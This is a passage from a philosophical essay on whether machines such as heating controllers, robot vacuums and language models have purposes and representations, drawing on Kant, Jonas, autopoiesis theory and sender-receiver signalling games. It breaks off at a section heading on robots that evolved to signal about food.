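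Defenders can answer that an invented goal predicts nothing until the behaviour is known. Suppose "make exactly this sequence" is a candidate goal for each of the 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of ten moves, and all these goals have equal weight. The goal that matches the actual sequence then contributes 1/1,048,576 × 1/11 to the agent score, or about 1 in 11.5 million. A device that repeats one move scores 1/286. The invented goal's score is lower by a factor of about 40,000 because its description has to include the whole behaviour.

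The answer works only with some way of preferring simple goals, and which goals are simple depends on the language used to describe them. Orseau and colleagues propose weights that favour short descriptions, but their experiments avoid the problem by using four balloons. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* faces the same choice, because if every possible goal is allowed, every deterministic behaviour gets the maximum score for some goal. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify which permissible ascription is better. They suspect the solution lies in limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

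Solving this problem would not settle whether a goal is the controller's own. If the household moves out and leaves the heating on, "it keeps the room at 20 °C" predicts the boiler's behaviour as well as before, so on the interpretation view the controller still has its goal. Dennett, who used the two-bitser to argue that our own purposes are no more original than a machine's, thinks there is nothing further to find out. His opponents can accept all the predictions and reply that the controller has no stake in the result, since a cold room does it no harm.

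## The view that only self-maintaining or conscious beings have purposes

On the self-maintenance view, a purpose requires a being for which things can go well or badly. Unlike a heating controller, a geranium is such a being, because it stays alive only by taking in water and light and replacing its own tissue, and cold can harm or kill it. A related view requires the being to be conscious, which probably excludes the geranium too.

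### Kant's watch and the artefact model

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant drew the classic contrast between machines and organisms. He observed that one wheel of a watch moves another but does not make it, and that a watch cannot replace a missing wheel, repair itself or produce more watches. A tree grows its own leaves, which feed it, so each part is both a means to the others and an end that the others serve. Kant thought that people have to judge organisms as if purposes explained them, but he did not claim to know that purposes are really at work in nature.

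*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) explains that Kant also saw a likeness between organisms and artefacts. Both have an intricate order that matter seems very unlikely to produce by itself. But an artefact gets its purpose from a maker or user, while an organism seems to pursue its own growth, survival and reproduction.

Nahas argues that many 20th-century scientists kept comparing organisms to tools but lost sight of the difference between them. The biologist Ernst Mayr, for example, declared in 1974 that the problem of teleology was solved. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if a program directs it, and that organisms have a genetic program, produced by natural selection, that directs the development of every cell. Nahas thinks this gets the order of explanation wrong. A tool or a program has a function because it contributes to some agent's goal, so we can't explain agents by comparing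 them to tools.

Nahas's account conflicts with the history view when the household stops caring about gas. On the history view, the controller's learned link is still for saving heat, but on Nahas's account it seems to have no purpose, because it no longer contributes to anyone's goal. His argument is plausible for tools, but it does not show that a machine could never be an agent itself. To show that, he would need to explain what agents have that machines lack.

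### What Jonas thought a machine lacks

In his 1953 critique of cybernetics, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that carrying out a purpose is different from having one. He was replying to the cyberneticians, who had called a target-seeking torpedo purposeful. On his account, a feedback machine exists whether or not it is running, but an organism must keep going to exist, so what happens to it matters to it. In an animal, need connects sensing with moving. A fox follows a scent because it is hungry, whereas a torpedo turns towards a sound because someone connected its microphones to its rudder.

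Jonas was doing more than defending living things against reduction to machinery. According to *Unity, Plasticity, Catastrophe*, an essay on order and pathology in the cybernetic era, incisive critics of the comparison between living things and machines worried less about reductionism than about putting vital "purpose" into technology.

The heating controller illustrates Jonas's point. The household can switch it off in May and on again in October without harming it. A hibernating dormouse burns fat all winter and dies if the fat runs out. The contrast is less sharp for dried seeds and frozen bacteria, which can stop almost all activity for years and start again. A defender of Jonas's view could say that seeds and bacteria have purposes only while they are active, but then the controller's periods of inactivity do not by themselves disqualify it.

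### Systems that produce themselves

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that carry out those processes, along with a boundary around them. In a living cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The cell therefore maintains its own organisation, unlike the heating controller, which keeps a temperature steady.

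Maturana and Varela did not at first think that this gave living things purposes, and they thought biology could do without talk of purpose. Varela later changed his mind. According to Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Varela and Andreas Weber published a teleological reading of autopoiesis in 2002, inspired by Jonas, and other researchers then developed it into a theory of norms.

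*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turns these ideas into three conditions meant to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. Popa's minimal agency has similar requirements, but Barandiaran and colleagues interpret them much more strictly.

An agent has to be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings. People can call a desk, a pen and a lamp a "workplace", but these things form one system only because people use them that way. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another, and so on without end. An agent therefore has to be a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest.

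**Interactional asymmetry.** An agent has to be a source of what happens between it and its environment. Rosenblueth and his co-authors used energy to distinguish active from passive behaviour, and so they classed a soaring bird as passive. Barandiaran and colleagues object that the bird uses small movements to control where the wind carries it. They require instead that the agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. In a simplified notation:

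dS/dt = F(S, E; p)  
dE/dt = G(S, E; p)  
Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and p is some of the conditions on their interaction. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment affect each other. The third is not, because only the system changes p. A diver on a cliff changes p when she pushes off, and gravity then pulls her down. Someone who slips falls in almost the same way, but he did not change p himself.

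Agency requires **normativity**, meaning that an agent's activity can succeed or fail by a norm that comes from the agent. A planet's motion doesn't meet this condition, because a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they aren't actions, because they don't succeed or fail by any norm of hers. An individual's norm can also be met without any action on its part, as when a kitten's mother warms it.

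A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane, it changes how it moves, and its own chemistry makes sugar good for it and poison bad. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, adds that goals replace equilibria in autonomous systems of this kind. A marble in a bowl settles into equilibrium at the bottom, but a bacterium has to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings to live.

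### A sensor, a robot vacuum cleaner and a language model

The window sensor does badly on all three conditions. Its battery, switch and radio do not produce or repair one another, and the magnet is part of the "sensor" mainly because people use the pieces together. The sensor supplies the energy for its message, but the movement of the window determines when it sends one. A missed message might waste some of the household's gas, but it does not threaten anything that keeps the sensor working.

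A robot vacuum cleaner that recharges itself is a harder case. Its driving keeps the battery charged and the battery keeps it driving, so the two processes form a small loop in which each would stop without the other. But its wheels and casing don't depend on this loop. If the battery goes flat, the robot stays intact and someone can start it again. The robot does better on interactional asymmetry, because it stops cleaning to connect itself to the mains.

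Whether the robot has a norm of its own depends on what determines when it recharges. Suppose its program sends it back to the dock at 15% charge, it uses 1% a minute, and the farthest corner is 12 minutes away. It arrives from there with 3% left. After two years the worn battery loses 1.5% a minute, so the same trip takes 18%, and the robot, which still turns back at 15%, stops on the way. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole system, acts on that system as an external constraint. A robot that raised its threshold as the battery aged would come closer to meeting the condition, since its norm would follow its own needs. The learning heating controller would not, because people decided that wasted gas should count against it.

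Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They conclude that these models lack individuality, because people build and maintain them and the models do nothing to produce themselves. It is even unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the model, the fixed mathematical operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

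Barandiaran and Almendros argue that the models also do not meet the requirement of normativity. The measure of error used to train a model comes from outside it, and a bad answer does not put the model's existence at risk. For example, they say a model can often find a mistake in its answer when asked, but does not "realize" it unprompted.

Barandiaran and Almendros reach a mixed verdict on interactional asymmetry. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, but it feeds each word it produces back into itself, so it partly creates the conditions for its next step. Developers extend this ability by adding memory, planning and access to other software. Barandiaran and Almendros still deny that the result is a genuine agent. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and say its output has the structure of purposeful activity because the model learned from texts that people wrote for their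 own purposes.

They were writing when programs of this kind did poorly on long tasks. Such programs have improved greatly since then, and many now check and correct their own work without a person asking. That undermines the example of the unnoticed mistake and strengthens the case for interactional asymmetry. It strengthens the case for individuality much less, since a program can correct its work for hours without doing anything to maintain the computers it runs on.

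### Whether purposes need consciousness

Someone might object that even a bacterium has nothing at stake. Sugar keeps it alive, but if it feels nothing, it is hard to see why staying alive should be good *for* it. On this argument, a result can matter only to a being with experiences. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there must be "something that it is like" to be that being.

Lavazza (2018), in *Human Beings and Robots*, asks what distinguishes people from robots that can achieve complex goals. The European Parliament had recently proposed a legal status for the most sophisticated robots, with criteria that included learning, adapting to the environment and not being biologically alive. Lavazza thinks these criteria are not enough to settle how similar such robots are to us, so he considers two marks of the mental, consciousness and intentionality. He accepts that a smart robot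 shows a kind of intentionality, but thinks it probably feels nothing when it detects a red wall. He concludes that a specific kind of directedness towards ends distinguishes human beings from smart robots, at least for now. He does not offer this directedness as a criterion, so it is hard to apply to an unfamiliar machine.

Consciousness is also hard to apply as a test. Lavazza points out that if a robot said "I feel hot", we could not challenge the report any more than we could challenge a person's. He also notes that much human mental activity is unconscious, so it is implausible that every purpose must be conscious. A woman who means to catch the early train still has that purpose while she is asleep. It is more defensible to claim that only a being capable of consciousness can have purposes. This requirement is weaker than Baker's demand for first-person thoughts, since an animal might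 feel pain without thinking "I".

One can consistently accept either the self-maintenance claim or the consciousness claim and reject the other. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent without saying that it feels anything, and they present agency as a way to avoid endless disputes over terms such as "conscious being". Conversely, if purposes need only consciousness, a program that ran on ordinary servers, did nothing to maintain them, and suffered whenever the room was cold could have the purpose of warming the room. It would not be an agent by the three conditions. Jonas came close to combining the two claims, because he thought even simple organisms have some degree of inwardness.

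### The homeostat and machines that repair themselves

In the late 1940s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that seems to narrow the gap between feedback devices and living things. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* explains that the machine has to keep certain "essential variables" within a range. When one leaves its range, the machine randomly varies other things it can control until the essential variables return. The homeostat had four connected units, each with a moving needle. If a needle swung too far, a switch moved that unit to another of its 25 settings. Together the four units had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations of settings.

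A heating controller built like this could recover from bad wiring, whereas an ordinary thermostat cannot change how it works after a failure. Suppose the room must stay between 15 °C and 25 °C, the system can cool as well as heat, and the controller can set *k*, the share of the error that it corrects, to −0.5, 2.2 or 0.5. Setting *k* to −0.5 is equivalent to the backwards wiring, and 2.2 overcorrects. Either value soon drives a cold room out of range, and the controller then picks another at random. With *k* = 0.5 the room settles at 20 °C, and the controller keeps that value.

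Defenders of the self-maintenance view can reply that Ashby chose the homeostat's essential variables. The homeostat wasn't harmed when a needle reached the end of its track, whereas a mouse with the wrong body temperature dies. But an engineer could build a robot whose motors burn out above 90 °C and which tries new ways of moving until they cool. The robot would have to stay below that temperature to keep working, whether or not anyone had programmed the limit.

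That robot still would not make its own parts. If it also printed and fitted replacements, including parts for the printer, Kant's contrast with the watch would largely disappear. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this because they hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. On their account, it would not matter that engineers built the robot for mining, although Popa would still trace its goals to the engineers. It is less clear how much a machine has to make for itself, since human bodies cannot make vitamin C and a patient with a pacemaker depends on a factory-made part.

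### Ends that don't serve survival

Critics can also question whether survival creates a norm at all. A candle flame helps to sustain itself by melting wax and drawing in air, but few people would say that it ought to. Defenders can answer that the flame doesn't regulate itself, since it does not change its behaviour when the wax runs low. This explains why the flame is not an agent, but not why continuing to exist should count as success for anything. Barandiaran and colleagues settle that question by definition, counting regulation as "adaptive" only if it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system. They acknowledge that they still need to explain how a system can be sensitive to norms that arise from its organisation as a whole. Barrett finds a related ambiguity in how researchers in this tradition define value and normativity.

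People also pursue ends that endanger their survival, as when they smoke, go on hunger strike or run into burning houses. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that habits, like bodies, can maintain themselves and have their own norms. Each cigarette harms the smoker's lungs but strengthens the habit. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly explain a philosopher's effort to write a good paper by her need to preserve her identity as a philosopher.

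This works for smoking and perhaps for a long hunger strike. It is much less convincing for a mother who dies pulling her child from a fire, since her act ends her habits along with her body. The purpose seems to be hers, even if the act maintains her family. The consciousness view explains this case more easily, because she can care about what happens after her death.

Another answer, from Nahas, is that agents pursue a way of life rather than mere survival. For example, a salmon that dies after spawning has still lived as salmon do. He concedes that the approach he builds on may leave it unclear which systems count as agents, whereas theories based on self-maintenance give a more definite physical account.

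Extending self-maintenance to habits makes it harder to exclude software, which might have something like habits. If a program's ways of acting kept one another going, and would fade without use, they would maintain themselves as the smoker's habit does. The learning heating controller doesn't qualify, since a score that people chose strengthens its link. But Barandiaran and colleagues themselves suggest that robots could be used to explore agency at the level of behaviour, and a robot with such habits might have norms of its own without being alive or repairing any of its parts.

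## When a message represents a state and when it only causes an effect

The window message stops the boiler by ordinary physical means. A cord run over pulleys from the window to the gas valve could do the same, since opening the window would pull the valve shut. Few people would say that the cord had told the valve anything. The message and the cord are both causes, so calling the message a representation ought to add something that isn't equally true of the cord.

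### Three tests

A representation can be wrong. If the contacts in the sensor's switch stick together, the sensor keeps transmitting "closed" while the window is open. The message is then false, although every part of the circuit still obeys the laws of physics. If the cord snaps, the boiler also burns gas with the window open, but it would be odd to call any part of the cord false. A sceptic can reply that the stuck contacts explain the first failure as fully as the snapped cord explains the second. Much of the case against representation in simple devices develops this reply.

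The same content can also travel by different media. The sensor could send "open" by cable or by radio, and a lodger could shout it up the stairs. But this is weak evidence of representation, because a chain could replace the cord, and that wouldn't show that either represents anything.

A better test is to change the code and keep the voltages. Suppose the sensor uses a cable, with 5 volts for "open" and 0 volts for "closed". A technician then reverses the switch, so that 5 volts now means "closed". The same 5-volt signal still stops the boiler, but the controller should now leave the boiler on. The correct response therefore depends on the code as well as the voltage.

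The cord is a weaker example of a message that represents a state, because the pull itself supplies the force that closes the valve. A voltage only selects what the controller does with its own power, so either voltage could do either job. But if a spring closed the valve whenever the cord went slack, a slack cord could do the job of a pull. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, accept that communication comes in degrees. In their clearest cases, one agent actively produces a sign that takes little effort to produce and is easy to control, and a separate agent actively uses it. The radio message comes much closer to this than the cord does.

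### Why a correlation cannot be wrong

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a theory that measures information by how much a signal reduces uncertainty about its source. A signal carries information about a state if the state's probability given the signal differs from its probability without it. The window message carries information about the window in this sense, as smoke does about fire, although no one has to send or read the smoke.

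If a message represented whatever it correlated with best, it could never be false. Suppose the sensor transmits "open" a hundred times, and in ten of those cases the window is closed but the magnet has dropped off. The message matches "the window is open" 90% of the time, but it matches "the window is open or the magnet has dropped off" every time. Its content would then be the longer condition, and the ten false alarms would be true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

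Requiring certainty, as Dretske did for indication, doesn't explain how a message can be false. Under that requirement, a sensor that sometimes gives false alarms never carries the information that the window is open, so it can't carry it falsely.

### A game with a sender and a receiver

The American philosopher David Lewis took a different approach in *Convention* (1969), where he described a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees the state of the world but can only send signals. The receiver, who sees only those signals, chooses an act, and both players' payoffs depend on whether the act suits the state. His example was Paul Revere's code, in which one lantern in a Boston church tower meant that the British were coming by land and two meant by sea.

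In the example house, the sensor is the sender and the controller is the receiver. They share these payoffs:

| | Window open | Window closed |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler off | 1 | 0 |
| Boiler on | 0 | 1 |

The sensor's rule links states to signals, and the controller's rule links signals to acts. With two signals there are two perfect arrangements, because either signal can be the one that links an open window to the boiler being off. Each is a Nash equilibrium, since neither device could raise the payoff by changing its rule alone. The sensor could also always send the same signal while the controller ignored it. This is an equilibrium too, but the average payoff is only 0.5 if the window is open half the time.

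The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, points out that switching the signals in the same way at both ends leaves every payoff unchanged, so nothing in the signals themselves makes one of them mean "open". But switching them only at the sensor's end, as the technician did, lowers the payoff from 1 to 0 in both states. The game is therefore a precise version of the test with the changed code.

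Lewis assumed rational players who already had beliefs about each other, so his model couldn't explain how anything comes to have meaning. Skyrms showed that natural selection or trial and error can produce the same arrangements without those beliefs, which matters for machines that develop their own signals. Engineers fix the sender's and receiver's rules in advance for ordinary household devices, but the structure is the same.

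The game also shows that information isn't enough. Skyrms observes that the signals can carry the maximum amount of information while the receiver does the wrong thing every time. For example, if a controller always ran the boiler when the window was open and stopped it when the window was closed, you could always tell from the boiler whether the window was open, but the controller would be useless for heating the house.

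### The information in a window message

Suppose the window is open half the time, and the signal is right 90% of the time in each state. When the controller receives "open", the probability that the window is open rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Skyrms measures the change by taking the binary logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities:

open: log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits  
closed: log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits

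The signal carries 0.85 bits in favour of an open window. Its total information is the average of the two figures, weighted by the new probabilities:

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × (−2.32) = 0.53 bits

A signal that was always right would carry 1 bit, and one that was right half the time would carry none.

For Skyrms, the content of the signal is the whole list of changes, ⟨0.85, −2.32⟩. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, and has no further use for how the probabilities have changed. He suggests that the content could be the list of new probabilities, ⟨0.9, 0.1⟩. We can then measure how far a signal is from the truth on a particular occasion as minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual state. When the window is open, the message is 0.15 bits from the truth, and when the window is closed, it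 is 3.32 bits away. This is a useful measure of accuracy, but it doesn't make the message false, since even a correct "open" falls a little short of the truth.

A message that passes through several devices can also lose information while keeping the same content. Skyrms's paper *The flow of information in signaling games* extends his account to chains of signals. If the sensor sends its message through a hub that, like the sensor, is right only 90% of the time, the controller receives the right signal 82% of the time, including the times when the two errors cancel out. The information falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32, about 60% of the original amount, but an "open" message from the hub surely still means that the window is open.

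Skyrms counts a signal as containing misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that isn't actual. This definition is too broad. Suppose a room has two windows, and it is equally likely that only the left one is open, that only the right one is open, or that both are closed. The sensor sends the same message when either window is open. When the left window is open, the message raises the probability that the right one is open from one third to one half, so by Skyrms's definition it contains misinformation. Godfrey-Smith argues about a similar case that such a signal is simply true, because a sender can leave something out without misleading anyone. He seems to be right, since a householder who gets the message learns truly that one of the windows is open, even though she doesn't learn which.

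### What the receiver needs

Millikan's solution is to look at how the receiver uses the signal. On her account, a signal's content is the condition under which acting on the signal has succeeded, and so has helped to keep the signal in use. Planer and Godfrey-Smith illustrate this with an animal whose visual system can't distinguish nutritious flies from harmless specks. The signal correlates with "fly or speck", but snapping at a speck brings no food, so the signal means "fly". Similarly, the window message correlates with "open or magnet dropped off", but stopping the boiler saves gas only if the window is open, so the message means "open".

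*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run for the trees when they hear a certain call. The call can mean "snake" even if snakes are rare and most calls are false alarms, because running helps the monkeys when there is a snake. Shea and colleagues distinguish this functional content from the informational content that Skyrms describes, and think both are useful.

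They also define functional content mathematically. In the simple case where sender and receiver share one payoff and the receiver always does the same thing on getting a message M, the weight of a state S is

P(S given M) × (payoff of that act in S − baseline)

if the payoff is above the baseline, and zero if it isn't. The baseline is the best average payoff the receiver could get by ignoring all messages. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a list that adds up to 1.

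Suppose the window is now open only 5% of the time, and the sensor is still right 90% of the time in each state. Of 1,000 readings, 50 come from an open window, and 45 of these produce "open". The other 950 come from a closed window, and 95 of these produce "open". So only 45 of the 140 "open" messages, about 32%, are correct. Leaving the boiler on scores 0 in either state. Stopping it gains 10 points if the window is open, because that saves a lot of gas, and loses 2 if it is closed. A controller that ignored all messages would do best to leave the boiler on, so the baseline is 0. When the message is "open", stopping the boiler is better, gaining about 1.9 points on average. Stopping beats the baseline only when the window is open, so the functional content of "open" is that the window is open, and the 95 "open" messages sent when it is closed are false.

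This is the result one would want, but it depends on how one assigns the points. The household could instead award 2 points for heating with the window closed, take away 10 for heating with it open, and give 0 whenever the boiler is off. In each state, the difference in points between stopping the boiler and running it is the same as before, so the controller should behave in the same way. But the baseline is now 1.4, and stopping the boiler always scores 0. By the definition, "open" therefore no longer has any functional content, while "closed", which had none under the old scoring, now means that the window is closed.

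One of Shea and colleagues' own cases shows a related problem. It has three equally likely states but only two messages, so the sender uses one message for the first two states. In the second state this leads to an act worth 4 points, where the best policy without messages would earn nothing. But that policy averages 4 points over all three states, so the second state doesn't beat the baseline, and the message's functional content is just the first state. It follows that the message is false in the second state, even though it helps the receiver there. (They write that false content first appears in a later case, which is hard to reconcile with their definition.)

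An obvious repair is to compare the two acts within each state. "Open" would then keep its meaning under either scoring, but "closed" would mean nothing because it leads the controller to do what it would have done anyway. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that their formula has problems, particularly with costly signals, and suggest that a more local baseline might help.

The idea behind functional content doesn't depend on the formula. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes uses of a signal that help to maintain it from uses that would undermine it if they became too common. A male vervet sometimes gives a fake alarm call to delay a rival. If nearly all alarms were fake, the monkeys would stop responding. Households would likewise disconnect their window sensors if nearly all the alarms came from fallen magnets. The distinction explains why these false alarms are errors, and it does so without assigning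 them a separate content.

Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, tries to solve the problem while staying closer to information. He holds that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which the sender uses different signals for different states. At that equilibrium "open" would always go with an open window, so a false alarm can count as a misrepresentation. Which equilibrium is nearest depends on how evolution or learning changes the players' rules, so the proposal is harder to apply to a sensor with a fixed program, unless the engineers' revisions from one model to the next count as such a process.

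### Reports and commands

Millikan holds that the simplest signals are both reports and commands. She calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. If a cable ran from the window sensor straight to the boiler, its signal would mean both that the window was open and that the boiler should stop.

Lewis distinguished reports from commands by asking which side has more discretion. If the controller also checks whether the pipes might freeze before it responds, the window message is a report. The off message is a command because the boiler has no discretion in how it responds. Under the simple rule in the example house, the controller always stops the boiler when the window message arrives, so that message is both a report and a command.

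Millikan points out that even a simple alarm call means danger here and now, because the time and place of the call are part of the signal. Planer and Godfrey-Smith add that listeners don't have to work out the time or place, since they only have to react when and where they hear the call. Radio devices don't have to work out the time either, as long as messages arrive promptly, but they do have to identify the place. A message from the attic reaches the controller in the same way as one from the kitchen, so the message must include an address, and the controller must store a record of which window that address belongs to.

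### Names that devices share

This need for shared names is one of the main problems Färber and colleagues address in their work on theories of meaning for connected devices. In their example, Alice asks a virtual assistant called Bob to switch on the hallway light when somebody enters the house, and to keep the light level below 50 lux. "Hallway" has to refer to the same place for both Alice and Bob. Whoever installs the system can arrange this, but the problem returns when a visitor wants to use the lights.

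A list of definitions doesn't solve this problem, because however long it gets, it only links symbols to other symbols. The controller's database might define "kitchen window" as "device 7", and "device 7" by a longer number. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Färber and colleagues conclude that a theory of meaning for devices has to include their sensors and actuators, several users and machines, and changes in the world over time. The signalling game meets part of this requirement, because it connects the symbol to both the window and the boiler. It is less suited to a house where people keep adding devices, since its simplest versions assume a fixed list of states and signals.

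The German philosopher Gottlob Frege noticed that two names can stand for the same thing without being interchangeable. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, but people had to discover that they were the same planet. Similarly, if one sensor reports that "device 7" is open and another reports that "kitchen window" is open, a controller with no record that both names refer to the same window may register two open windows instead of one.

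Färber and colleagues also compare three theories of truth. On the correspondence theory, the message "closed" from the sensor with the stuck contacts is false because the window is open. On the coherence theory, a statement is true if it is consistent with what one already knows, so the controller could notice that "closed" conflicts with a rapid fall in temperature. On the consensus theory, a statement is true if observers agree on it, so a second sensor could expose the mistake. Färber and colleagues want a theory that takes account of all three. For the window, however, coherence and agreement seem to help detect a false message rather than make it false. On a mild day, two sensors with the same fault could both report "closed" while the window was open, and the temperature would be consistent with their reports.

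### The Watt governor

The best-known case against representation in simple control systems concerns James Watt's eighteenth-century governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. As the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

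In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted the governor with an imaginary computer that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The computer would use representations at every step, but he argued that the governor uses none. The angle of the governor's arms is correlated with the engine's speed, but he held that correlation isn't representation, and that calling the angle a representation explains nothing further about how the governor works.

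He also argued that the correlation holds only when the engine is running steadily. At a constant spindle speed *s*, in radians a second, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = g/(l × s²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the arms. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 38° at 5 radians a second and 57° at 6. Suppose someone disconnects a heavy machine and the engine suddenly speeds up from one to the other. The arms need time to rise, so for a moment they are still near 38° while the spindle is turning at 6. Van Gelder thought that equations in which the angle and the speed continuously affect each other describe this relation better than talk of one standing for the other.

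William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arms do represent the speed. The valve can't respond directly to the speed of the flywheel, so the governor needs a part that puts the speed into a form the linkage can use. Bechtel identifies something represented (the speed), something that represents it (the angle of the arms) and something that uses the representation (the valve). This structure is close to that of the signalling game. A defender of his view can even use the delay to support it, by saying that the arms briefly misrepresent the speed.

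The governor does fairly well on the three tests. If a hinge jams at 38° while the engine races, the arm angle misrepresents the speed. An electric speedometer could replace the arms, and the engine would still run steadily if someone reversed both ends of the linkage. Van Gelder seems to be right that his equations predict everything the governor does without mentioning representation. But they don't explain why the arms are there, or why an engineer should free the jammed hinge rather than just record a new value for the friction. Bechtel's description helps answer those questions because it gives the arms a function they can fail to perform.

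### Labels on the same voltages

Another deflationary argument, in Dewhurst's *Rejecting the Received View*, uses the example of a logic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts counts as 1 and 0 volts as 0, this is an AND gate, but if the labels are swapped, it is an OR gate. Dewhurst says that the circuit by itself computes neither function, and that representational content in computing systems exists only relative to an outside observer.

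Suppose a gate of this type controls the boiler. One input is at 5 volts when the window is closed, the other is at 5 volts when the room is cold, and an output of 5 volts runs the boiler. On one labelling, the gate runs the boiler if the window is closed *and* the room is cold. On the other, it stops the boiler if the window is open *or* the room is warm. These descriptions are equivalent, and an observer can choose either labelling, but she can't choose whether the first input concerns the window or something unrelated.

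Dewhurst's stronger example is a pair of computers with identical internal workings, one playing chess and the other predicting the stock market. He also uses Dennett's drinks machine, and says that what its internal state represents depends on things like the country it is in and the coin it accepts most often. But these are facts about the machine's surroundings and history, and an observer can be mistaken about them. The examples show that a device's internal workings don't settle what its signals represent, but not that an observer's interpretation does.

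### Do simple responders need representations?

In 1986 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, have no mental representations. A paramecium responds to properties such as the brightness of light, which laws of nature connect directly with its movements. People can also respond to properties that don't figure in any law, such as being a crumpled shirt. No simple detector could pick out crumpled shirts as such, so Fodor thought that people must represent an object as a crumpled shirt, usually by inferring this from its other properties.

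By this standard a thermostat doesn't need mental representations, because it responds to temperature. Being an open window is more like being a crumpled shirt, since windows come in many forms, but the sensor responds to the strength of a magnetic field rather than to open windows as such. A controller that inferred an open window from street noise, a draught and the time of day would have a better claim to mental representations. But Fodor's argument is about *mental* representations, and a radio message need not be a thought.

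Mattingly and Cibralic's textbook *Machine Agency* asks how to distinguish machines that can act from machines that can't. In an earlier article, they proposed a much less demanding account of representation, which keeps only the features needed to explain action. On this account, representing is whatever a thermostat does with its thermometer. The thermostat responds to the thermometer's state, not directly to the room's temperature. If someone holds an ice cube against the thermometer, the boiler comes on in a warm room, and the easiest explanation is that the thermometer was standing in for the room but gave the wrong temperature.

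This minimal account of what the thermometer contributes is sensible, but its drawback is that it makes representation very common. The arms of the governor count as representing something, and the float in a toilet cistern probably does too. Someone who accepts the account can agree with Fodor that thermostats have no thoughts, and will also need evidence other than representation to show that a machine is an agent.

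Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain why critics and defenders of representation find it hard to agree. They think people are too eager to detect signs because everyone has so much practice with words and maps, so they describe marginal cases in terms that fit only the clear ones. Critics point to the differences between these cases and see an illusion of explanation, while defenders think the description still works if one keeps those differences in mind.

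How much is explained by saying that a message represents a state seems to depend on the structure of the signals. For a window message with two values, the rule "when this code arrives, stop the boiler" explains nearly as much. But in a temperature message with five binary digits, 10111 stands for 23 °C and 11101 for 29 °C, so the order of the digits matters as well as how many are 1s. There are 32 possible messages, and a controller that subtracts each reading from the set point will respond correctly to one it has never received. A list of 32 separate causes and effects would cover the same cases but leave out what they have in common, which is that each message stands for a temperature.

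### Which depends on which

A signal can correlate with a state without having a purpose, but a correlation can't be wrong. The accounts that allow for error all add a standard of success, which may be a shared payoff, the signal's past benefits or the job an engineer gave it. So a signal that can represent a state falsely seems to need a purpose, at least in the modest sense of having a function.

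A device with representations doesn't necessarily have a purpose of its own. Suppose a plasterer working in the house wants the boiler to run whenever a window is open, because warm moving air dries the walls. He changes one line in the controller's program. The window message still reports that the window is open, but it is now a command to heat the room, and stopping the boiler is now a mistake. This standard changed because the plasterer wanted something different, not because either device did.

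Goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a representation of the goal. If Bechtel is right about the governor, its arms represent the engine's current speed, but nothing in it represents the speed it is supposed to keep. That speed depends on the weight of the parts and the geometry of the linkage. Similarly, an old dial thermostat has no stored number for the target temperature.

A message that can be false is therefore good evidence that something or someone has a use for it. To find out whose purpose it serves, we have to ask who is worse off when it is false. If the sensor's contacts stick, the controller works as before but the household pays for the wasted gas, so the message serves the household's purpose.

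## What happens when machines develop their own signals

An engineer decided which code the window sensor sends for "open". But in some experiments, robots and neural networks have developed signals that nobody designed, so no designer's decision can determine what those signals mean. Anyone who holds the maker view has to explain their meaning in some other way or deny that they have any.

### Robots that evolved to signal about food

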